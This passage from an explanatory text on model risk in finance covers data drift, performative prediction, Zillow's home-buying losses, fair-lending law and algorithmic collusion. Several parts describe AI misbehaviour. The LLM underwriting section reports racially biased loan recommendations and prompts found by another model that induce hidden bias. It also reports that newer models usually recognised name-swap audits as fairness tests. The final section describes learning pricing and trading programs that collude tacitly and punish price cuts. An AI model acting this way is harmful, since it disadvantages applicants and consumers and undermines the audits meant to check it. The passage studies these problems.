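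Payment holidays also changed what the records meant. US law required lenders to keep reporting borrowers as up to date during an agreed holiday if they were up to date before it. A model trained on records from those months would learn to treat some people who could not pay as reliable.

Higher interest rates can make a decision wrong even when the prediction behind it is accurate. The Bank of England raised its main rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023. If higher funding costs cut the hypothetical lender's earnings on a repaid loan from £800 to £600, the threshold falls from 13.8% to 10.7%, much as it did when recoveries fell.

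### How lenders measure drift

Distribution shift, which practitioners often call drift, can affect the mix of applicants, the link between their details and repayment, or both. A common measure of change in the mix is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into score bands and adds up, over all the bands,

(share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

For example, 50% of applicants were once in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index for this change is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063. Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a serious shift. But if the default rates in the three bands are 3%, 8% and 20%, the expected default rate for all applicants has risen from 7.9% to 9.6%, an increase of about a fifth that analysts using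 these thresholds would dismiss.

The index also does not measure repayment. If the same kinds of people apply and 30% more of them default, it stays at zero. To find that problem, the lender has to compare predicted with actual defaults. Among 1,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 12%, the lender expects 120 defaults, and chance alone would usually produce between 100 and 140. A 30% increase would bring the count to 156, which is a clear warning. Among 100 loans, the same increase means about 16 defaults instead of 12, which could easily be chance. The range of 100 to 140 is calculated as if borrowers default independently, but many default together in a recession, so the true range is wider.

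If a model predicts outcomes over 12 months, its predictions can't be fully compared with actual outcomes until a year later. Payments missed in the first few months give an earlier indication, but they are another proxy.

### When lenders and borrowers respond

Changes in behaviour can make a model unreliable even in a stable economy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because past data reflect how people chose to act under the old rules. When a government relies on those patterns of behaviour to set new rules, people adjust and the patterns change. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

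*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, lenders increasingly securitised their loans, bundling them and selling them to investors. Investors saw a few recorded facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, so a lender that planned to sell the loan had less reason to check anything else.

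In a hypothetical case, two borrowers have the same credit score, the same loan size and no proof of income. A lender that plans to keep its loans phones both employers, learns that one borrower is about to lose her job, and lends only to the other. Borrowers who pass such checks default 10% of the time, and those who fail them would default 30% of the time. Once the lender starts selling its loans, it stops phoning and approves both. If the two types are equally common, the default rate doubles to 20%. A model fitted to the earlier records still predicts 10%, because the facts it uses are the same for both types.

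Rajan and colleagues found that lenders came to set interest rates using only the facts reported to investors. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in the blog post *Great Title* (2009), a model fitted when securitisation was low later systematically underpredicted defaults. The errors affected borrowers with little documentation, low credit scores or large loans relative to the house's value, for whom unrecorded information matters most.

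Falling house prices also caused defaults and would affect people with large loans most, so either prices or incentives could explain that part of the pattern. The change in interest rates is stronger evidence about incentives, because lenders set the rates before anyone defaulted. In the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, Rajan describes the neglect of incentives as "a fundamental cause" of the models' failure, which allows for other causes.

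Borrowers also change their behaviour in response to credit scores. In the United States, companies charged people to be added as authorised users on strangers' well-managed credit cards, which could raise their scores without improving their finances. FICO, which produces the most widely used US credit score, announced in 2007 that a new version would ignore authorised-user accounts. It later decided to count them, with a filter intended to exclude the paid ones. The episode shows that some people manipulate their scores, but not how many. Some responses are harmless, since a borrower who pays off card debt to improve a score also owes less.

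### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such responses. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. Ordinary training looks for the model θ with the smallest average loss on a fixed set of cases. In their theory, the cases depend on the model in use, and D(θ) stands for the distribution of cases that results from using θ. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

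average loss of θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

Changing the model now changes both the predictions and the people or outcomes that it has to predict.

For a lender whose higher charges for risky borrowers cause some of the defaults, suppose that

true default rate = 6% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

A prediction of 10% produces a true rate of 11%. The lender retrains and predicts 11%, which produces a rate of 11.5%. The next round of retraining leads to a rate of 11.75%, and further rounds bring it closer to 12%. A prediction of 12% matches the rate it produces, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

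Retraining does not always converge. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, a prediction of 10% would lead to 18%, then 27.6%, then 39.1%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes do not respond too strongly to the model. In this example, with squared error loss, the factor must be below 1.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can also be far from the best one. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the average squared error at the stable prediction of 12% is 0.106. If the lender predicted 0% and charged accordingly, 6% of borrowers would default and the error would fall to 0.060. The prediction would be too low, but the lower charges would make defaults rarer and so easier to predict. Neither figure measures the lender's profit, which also depends on the interest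 it gives up.

In practice, the lender does not know the 0.5 in advance. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that performative prediction assumes a smooth response instead of deriving one from what people want. The lender would have to measure the response, for instance by offering similar borrowers different rates at random.

### Zillow's home-buying business

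In 2018 the US property website Zillow began a business, Zillow Offers, that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Each purchase depended on a forecast of the resale price months later. On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

The results announcement from Zillow (2021) establishes the main financial facts:

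- Zillow reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for.
- It expected to lose a further $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes that it had yet to buy.
- Revenue from Zillow Offers was $1.17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $186 million a year earlier.
- The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax, so it would have lost about $118 million even without the write-down.

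Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032. The write-down comes to about $31,000 per home bought, or 8% of the average sale price.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", but unpredictability alone cannot explain a loss of this size. If the forecasts had been too high for some homes and too low for others, the errors would largely have cancelled out over thousands of purchases. The errors must therefore have been mostly in the same direction. A slowdown in price growth that the model did not predict would have this effect, because it would make the forecasts for a whole region too high at once.

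Adverse selection would have the same effect without any change in the market. Suppose the model values two homes at $400,000 each because their recorded features are identical. One is worth $420,000 because of its quiet street, and the other $380,000 because of damp. The model is right on average. But if Zillow offers $400,000 for each, only the owner of the damp house accepts, and Zillow overpays by $20,000. Testing the model on all recent house sales would not reveal the problem, because Zillow buys only the homes whose owners accept its offer.

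Growth targets are a third possible cause. Press accounts after the closure claimed that managers had raised offers to buy more homes. If so, some of the overpayment was due to a management decision rather than a model error. The announcement does not mention this, although the sixfold rise in revenue shows how fast the business was growing. Growth also meant that Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead, because homes that wait longer for repairs are sold later. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company had stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, citing a backlog of renovations. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found prices too hard to forecast more than about six months out.

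Zillow's internal records could help distinguish between these causes. An unforeseen market slowdown would make the forecasts too high both for homes Zillow bought and for those it failed to buy. With adverse selection, the errors would be concentrated in the homes it bought. If managers raised offers, the prices paid would exceed what the model recommended. The announcement contains none of these comparisons. It shows that Zillow overpaid while expanding very quickly, and a constant level of adverse selection is unlikely to explain losses that jumped so sharply in one quarter. The published figures are not enough to blame the algorithm alone.

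### When retraining helps and when it reinforces the error

Retraining on recent data works best when conditions have changed for everybody and outcomes arrive quickly. A lender predicting default within 12 months has to wait a year for outcomes, which may by then be a poor guide to current conditions. A model retrained on loans from 2021 would have reflected unusually low default rates just as interest rates started to rise. Using several years of records reduces the effect of an unusual year but makes the model slower to adapt to a lasting change.

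Selective labels make retraining better at correcting underestimates of default risk than overestimates. If the model predicts a 10% default rate for self-employed applicants and the true rate is 18%, the lender approves them, sees the extra defaults and raises its estimate. If the model predicts 18% and the true rate is 8%, the lender declines them all and never sees that the prediction was wrong. It gives up £336 on every such loan, however often it retrains on its own records.

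Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated this process with data from Taiwan, China and the United States. Their artificial bank started with a random sample of clients. At each step it drew new applicants, accepted those its current model predicted would repay, and retrained on the enlarged group. The researchers compared the bank's model with one that had data on every outcome. The bank's accuracy fell slightly, but its precision and recall, two standard measures of how well a model identifies the cases of interest, rose over time. An observer would conclude that the system was improving, even though its data were becoming less representative.

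Retraining cannot restore information that nobody collects any more. In the mortgage example, a retrained model would predict 20% for both borrowers, which is right on average, but the predictions would not show which of them was about to lose her job.

When a lender's interest rates cause defaults, retraining its model on those defaults can push the rates higher. The lender therefore needs to know whether a rise in defaults comes from the economy or from its own model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem for models that receive a continuous stream of data. To distinguish the two causes, a lender could keep a small random group of borrowers on a fixed interest rate. If defaults rise equally in that group and among the other borrowers, the economy is the likelier cause. If they rise only where the model sets the rate, retraining on those defaults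 would make the problem worse.

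## Unequal treatment and the choice between models

A lender that wrongly declines all self-employed applicants loses profit but usually breaks no law. If the people it misjudges share a race or sex, it may also be discriminating. US law generally bars lenders from using race or sex as a model input, but a model without these inputs can produce much the same decisions as one that has them.

### Proxies for race and sex

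A postcode can reveal a good deal about an applicant's ethnicity, for example if 70% of its residents belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 10% elsewhere. If minority borrowers in the training records defaulted more often, perhaps because earlier lenders charged them more, a model that uses the postcode will predict a higher risk for everyone who lives there. Removing the postcode may change little, because an applicant's employer, phone and shopping habits can together reveal almost as much. A lender could remove every input correlated with ethnicity, but in the United States that would include income and debt, and the model could then predict very little.

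Removing inputs can even hurt the people the lender wants to protect. Suppose that among applicants with short credit histories, 20% of those who grew up in the country default, but only 8% of recent immigrants, who haven't had time to build a history. If a quarter of these applicants are immigrants, a model that cannot tell the two groups apart predicts a 17% default rate for everyone. The invented lender, with its 13.8% threshold, would decline them all. If the model included immigrant status as an input, the lender would approve the immigrants.

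Fair-lending lawyers use a narrower definition of a proxy. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. Income would not usually qualify, because it also affects whether a person can repay.

Upstart is a US online lending platform whose model uses data on applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, claimed that using this data led to higher charges for people who had attended colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but stopped grouping colleges by average admission-test scores and agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. The monitor found no single input that was likely to be a close proxy for race, national origin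 or sex, but its method could not rule out proxies that the model builds internally by combining inputs.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and using a close proxy for that characteristic generally counts. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

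Calibration and equal error rates are two statistical measures of fairness based on a model's mistakes. A model is calibrated for a group if its predictions match the group's actual default rates, so that about 30% of members default when their predicted risk is 30%. Error rates are equal if the lender declines the same share of good payers and approves the same share of defaulters in each group.

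In this invented example, the model gives every applicant a predicted risk of either 5% or 30%, and the lender approves those at 5%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Predicted 5%, approved | 800, of whom 40 default | 400, of whom 20 default |
| Predicted 30%, declined | 200, of whom 60 would default | 600, of whom 180 would default |
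| Good payers declined | 140 of 900 (15.6%) | 420 of 800 (52.5%) |
| Defaulters approved | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

The predictions are exactly right in both groups, but a good payer in group B is more than three times as likely to be declined. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

share of good payers declined = d / (1 − d) × (1 − v) / v × c

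Here d is the group's default rate, v is the share of declined applicants who would have defaulted, and c is the share of defaulters whom the lender declines. If v and c are the same in both groups but d differs, the share of good payers declined must also differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Calibration and their version of equal error rates are compatible only if the groups have the same default rate or the model predicts perfectly.

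The lender could make one error rate equal across the two groups. To decline only 15.6% of good payers in group B, it would have to approve about 422 of the 600 applicants with a predicted risk of 30%. Each of these loans loses £940 on average, so the change would cost about £397,000 of the £612,000 the lender was making. It would also approve 73% of group B's defaulters, compared with 40% of group A's, and many of those people would be worse off for having borrowed. Applying a different rule to each group would also be disparate treatment.

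### Evidence from mortgages and credit files

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines who gains when lenders replace logistic regression with machine learning. The study used data on more than nine million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to predict serious delinquency within three years. Its machine-learning model, a random forest that averages many decision trees, was more accurate overall than logistic regression, but it was less likely to lower the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others. In a simulated loan market, it widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

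Fuster and colleagues attribute most of this change to the random forest's flexibility, and little to the model inferring race from other inputs. For example, if default risk rises steeply below a certain income, a simpler model would understate the risk for low earners. A flexible model corrects this error, which raises predicted risk most in groups with many low earners. Removing proxies for race would not reverse that increase. The study covers only approved mortgages, and its results for interest rates depend on the simulated market.

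In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that US credit scores were roughly 5–10% less accurate for minority and low-income borrowers. The main cause was sparse credit files, and letting the scoring model use race would have helped little. Noisy data are especially harmful to a group with a high average default rate. If the invented lender knew nothing about the individuals in group B, it would predict a 20% risk of default for each of them and decline everyone, including the 800 who would repay. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would roughly halve the disparity in mortgage approvals. The estimate relies on a model of how lenders behave, but it suggests that better data can reduce unequal outcomes without sacrificing accuracy.

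*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) examines lenders' decisions using confidential US mortgage applications. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and borrowed more relative to their resources, and automated underwriting systems that did not use race approved them less often. Recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in denials, and unrecorded ones explained at least part of the remaining one to two percentage points.

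*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* gives more weight to unequal treatment. It finds that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they dealt with the same bank and loan officer. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller and the gaps in cost slightly larger. The two papers differ on how much unequal treatment remains. But if Bhutta and colleagues are right, most of the gap comes from neutral criteria, and a law that covers only disparate treatment would not address that part.

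### Language models as underwriters

Language models take in whole documents, so their input may include names and addresses that a conventional scoring model never receives. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points.

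The paper gives two credit-score equivalents for the average approval gap, about 120 points in its results section and 52 in its introduction, so that comparison is less reliable than the gap itself. Similar disparities appeared across eight models from three developers, and when only a name or a city signalled race. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points.

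Tests of newer models have found no such gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Only the applicants' names differed between groups. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

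When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked, nearly always described the task as a fairness test. The researchers therefore also disguised the comparison by varying the applicants' qualifications. The models seldom described this version as a fairness test unprompted, and again there was no significant gap. The lending results are weaker than the hiring results because the lending rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the size an earlier study had reported. The researchers collected more rankings for hiring and could rule out a penalty of that size. Newer models may well be fairer, but the applications and prompts also differed from those that Bowen and colleagues used.

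A model can make equal decisions about two groups while processing them differently internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or white people. The model approved both groups at equal rates. The researchers then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations for the two sets of names. Adding a multiple of this difference partway through the model's calculations reversed nearly all decisions in some conditions. The paper is a preliminary draft and does not represent the Bank's views.

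The added signal was 5 to 40 times the natural difference, so the experiment does not reflect ordinary use. A more practical concern is that another language model, used to search for effective prompts, found some that produced bias against Black applicants without openly asking for it. A lender that changes its prompt or fine-tunes its model should therefore repeat the fairness tests.

### Choosing between equally accurate models

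Developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well, by changing the inputs, the settings or the random numbers used in training. As *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, some of these will have more of a disparate impact than others. Suppose the invented lender can choose between the model in the earlier table and one that is better at identifying good payers in group B and worse in group A:

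| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 800 | 720 |
| Approved in group B | 400 | 480 |
| Defaults among approved applicants | 60 | 60 |
| Profit | £612,000 | £612,000 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The adverse impact ratio is group B's approval rate divided by group A's. The lender has no profit reason to prefer either model. Model 2 approves 80 more people in group B and 80 fewer in group A, so the choice depends on how much the lender values a smaller gap in approval rates. A lender that keeps Model 1 because its developers built it first is also making that choice, probably without noticing.

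*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find it. Plaintiffs are poorly placed to search for one, but a developer can train hundreds of versions with different settings and inputs, and record the accuracy and adverse impact ratio of each. A developer can also use adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to detect disparities and uses its output to correct the first. Either way, the developer should check the chosen model on fresh records because, as with the best of 1,000 backtests, the fairest of several hundred versions owes some of its apparent fairness to luck.

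### How much accuracy Upstart should give up

The monitor of Upstart's lending used the traditional three-step US test for disparate impact. The first step is to determine whether the model disproportionately harms a protected group, the second is whether it serves a legitimate business need, and the third is whether a less discriminatory alternative would still serve that need.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, found significant gaps in approval between Black and white applicants. Its second report explains that these figures did not adjust for creditworthiness, so they did not establish a violation. The monitor's method requires a search for alternative models whenever an adverse impact ratio is below 0.90 and statistically significant, and these figures met that test. The search found a model that would have reduced the gap. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the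 monitor recommended a procedure for future versions. Upstart adopted nearly all of it, but refused the rule on how much accuracy it should give up.

Invented figures can illustrate the dispute. The existing model scores 0.880 for accuracy, but because the test sample is limited, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.870 to 0.890. The alternative scores 0.874, which is acceptable under the monitor's rule because it lies within that range. Upstart measures the difference between the two models directly. Both models score the same applicants, so much of the random error cancels out, and the difference might be 0.006, give or take 0.002. The alternative is clearly less accurate by this method.

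Upstart's method is better at detecting a loss of accuracy, but a detectable loss can still be too small to matter. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warns that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must be as accurate as the existing model, because they built that model to maximise accuracy. It also argues that a lender which tolerates a 5% decline before rebuilding its own model can hardly call the same decline unacceptable in a fairer one. Upstart replies that the company relies on outside lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy.

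The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because the width of the range depends partly on the number of test records. A lender with few records would have to accept a large loss of accuracy, and one with millions almost none. Estimating the cost in money would be more informative. If a fairer model reduced the invented lender's £612,000 profit by £6,000 and approved 60 more people in group B, a court could at least judge whether that was reasonable. The monitor did estimate business effects, with mixed results. It conceded that a court might side with Upstart, and the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement.

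### Insurance

A lender declines people because it expects them not to repay, whereas an insurer expects some customers to cost more than they pay. Actuarial fairness means that each customer pays the expected cost of their own risk, while solidarity means that customers share costs, especially those due to characteristics they did not choose.

The European Union has chosen solidarity between the sexes in insurance pricing. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices. The ruling applied to new contracts from 21 December 2012. If car insurance costs £600 for a man and £400 for a woman, and equal numbers buy it, both now pay £500. The same principle benefits women who buy life annuities, because women live longer on average and their annuities cost more to provide.

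Proxies can bring back part of the difference. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women drive cars with large engines, and engine size has no effect of its own on claims. An insurer that prices by engine size would charge £560 for large engines and £440 for small ones. Men would then pay £536 on average and women £464. European Commission guidance allows factors correlated with sex only if they are genuine risk factors in their own right, which would exclude engine size here. In real data, engine size may be linked to claims both directly and through its correlation with sex, and the two are difficult to separate.

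Colorado has taken a position between the two principles. A 2021 law covers insurers' use of outside consumer data and of models built on that data. It forbids disproportionately negative outcomes for protected groups that exceed what a reasonable connection to insurance losses and costs would justify. Rules in force since November 2023 require life insurers to govern and test these systems, and the state extended the rules to private car and health insurers in October 2025.

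A 2023 draft regulation proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums between racial groups after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. Insurers would have to examine individual inputs if they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums. The estimates of race will be wrong for some people, which tends to make real gaps look smaller.

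### US lending law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never previously held that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

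The new rule took effect on 21 July. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* reports that the rule still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics. A boosted model that unintentionally assembled a proxy for race would therefore appear to be outside the rule. It is less clear whether the rule applies if a lender discovers the proxy and keeps using the model.

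Two lawsuits challenge the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May. Two of the four, BLDS and SolasAI, sell discrimination testing to lenders, so they have a financial interest in the result. BLDS also worked on the Upstart monitorship. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second suit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

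Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows them. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon their tests, because that Act and many state laws still apply.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, an input similar to Upstart's education data. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the claims.

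### The case for and against disparate-impact liability

The legal argument is about the wording of the 1974 Act. The CFPB says the Act lacks the language about effects that has supported disparate-impact claims under other laws. The plaintiffs in Washington reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court, in a 1971 employment case, treated the same phrase as covering effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

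The practical case against liability is that approval gaps often reflect differences in income and credit history that the lender did not create. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a post on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, objects to broad theories of disparate impact that do not demonstrate causation. Critics also argue that lenders who fear lawsuits will choose models by their racial results, which comes close to disparate treatment. The Upstart dispute shows that even a willing lender cannot find out in advance how much accuracy the law requires it to give up.

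The three-step test answers part of this, because a gap alone does not make a model illegal. A lender can keep a model that serves a real business need unless an alternative would serve it with less harm. Supporters add that a rule about intentions suits loan officers better than learned models, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The argument for liability is strongest in cases like the choice between Model 1 and Model 2, where the wider gap earns the lender nothing. It is weaker when the alternative is less accurate, because neither Congress nor the courts have said how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap.

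## Many firms optimising in the same market

A firm can still lose money using a fair, accurate and well-tested model if its competitors use similar ones. Each firm assumes that its own trades won't move the market price, which is reasonable for one small firm. But when many firms sell together, they push the price down and cause losses that none of them allowed for. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that firms' collective behaviour can threaten the financial system even where each firm manages its own risks well.

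Lending has a similar problem. Suppose five lenders each wrongly decline 20% of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, only about one in 3,000 such applicants is declined by all five. If the lenders all use the same model, they make the same errors, and one in five such applicants is declined everywhere.

Nagaraj and Lee develop a mathematical theory of why adding more firms does not remove the risk from a model they share. A standard formula illustrates the idea. If each of N firms makes errors with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two firms have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is

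s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

If 100 firms each make errors with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard deviation of their average error is 1% when the errors are independent. If the correlation between any two firms' errors is 0.5, it is 7.1%, and adding more firms hardly reduces it.

### How one loss forces further sales

A hypothetical fund has £10 million of capital from its investors and borrows another £40 million, so it holds £50 million of shares. Its risk limit caps its holdings at five times its capital. The shares fall by 2% and the fund loses £1 million. It now has £9 million of capital and £49 million of shares, but the limit allows only £45 million, so it sells £4 million.

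Now suppose that 20 funds hold the same shares under the same limit, and that every £100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Together they sell £80 million, and the price falls by another 0.8%. Each fund loses a further £0.36 million and has to sell £1.44 million more. The rounds of selling get smaller and eventually stop. With 60 funds, each fund's second loss is larger than its first, and the selling ends only after the funds have shrunk a great deal.

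| Funds holding the same shares | Total fall in price | Loss per fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | £1.0 million |
| 20 | 3.2% | £1.5 million |
| 60 | 14% | £5.5 million |

A fund that tests itself against a 2% fall, assuming it can sell at the current price, will predict a loss of £1 million in all three cases. The hidden assumption is that nobody else has to sell at the same time. The fund cannot check this from its own records, because they do not show what other funds hold. The example leaves out bargain hunters, who would limit the fall if they bought soon enough.

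### The August 2007 losses

Quantitative equity funds choose shares using statistical models. Many buy the shares their model ranks highly and sell short a similar value of those it ranks poorly, so gains and losses from movements in the overall market largely cancel out. In the week of 6 August 2007, several such funds suffered record losses within days, although the S&P 500 index of large US companies ended the week slightly higher.

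Because the funds kept their positions secret, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. Each day, the strategy bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and shorted the best. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. With leverage of eight to one, which Khandani and Lo considered plausible for such funds, it would have lost about a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening.

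They suggest that at least one large fund or bank trading desk closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. It sold the shares it owned, which pushed their prices down, and bought back the shares it had shorted, which pushed those prices up. Funds with similar positions lost money on both sides. Some reached their risk limits and closed positions too, which caused more losses.

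Friday's rebound supports this account, because prices probably would not have recovered if bad news about the companies had moved them. A fund that closed its positions on Thursday missed the recovery. Khandani and Lo lacked the funds' trading records, so they presented their explanation as a hypothesis and could not identify the first seller.

Competition had made the funds more fragile. The simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so funds had to borrow more to keep their returns up. Each fund's extra borrowing also put its rivals at greater risk, because the fund would have to sell more after a loss.

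Similar trades by heavily indebted funds remain a concern in government bond markets. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that hedge funds had amplified movements in UK government bond yields by reducing their leverage after the conflict in the Middle East began, though the market absorbed the sales. The November edition (2026) reported that, according to market contacts, the same behaviour had contributed to a rise in French yields, with limited effects elsewhere. Both findings hold whether or not the funds used AI.

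### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Firms hurt each other in forced selling, but learning algorithms can also settle on behaviour that benefits all the firms at their customers' expense. Suppose two shops each earn £150 a week when both charge a high price and £100 when both charge a competitive one. A shop that undercuts the other earns £200 that week. If the rival responds with three weeks of competitive prices, the first shop earns £500 over the four weeks instead of £600, so undercutting does not pay. Human cartels rely on the threat of this response, and their members usually have to talk to set it up.

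Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could get there without talking. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each action, the program updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

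Here α controls how fast the program learns, and δ the weight it gives to future profit. In the main experiment, two programs sold competing products and chose from 15 prices. Each based its choice only on the prices that both had charged in the previous period, which gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. The programs tried prices at random at first and gradually did so less often. Their instructions did not mention cooperation, and they could not send messages.

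The programs' profits typically reached 70% to 90% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. In the main case the figure was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both returned to high prices within several periods. The programs had therefore learned to punish price cuts, rather than just failing to discover that lower prices could be profitable. Competition law in most countries targets agreements between firms, and the programs kept prices high without any agreement.

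### Two ways that trading programs can collude

Traders who know that a share is underpriced can collude by buying less of it. Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth £12 more than its price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by £1. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by £8, and each makes £16,000. If they collude and each buys 3,000, the price rises by only £6 and each makes £18,000. Everyone else then trades at a price that is £6 too low instead of £4.

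Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market of this kind. Several Q-learning speculators receive private information about an asset's value. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, which adds noise, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. The speculators earned more than they would have by competing, prices reflected less of their information, and the market became less liquid. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms behind these results.

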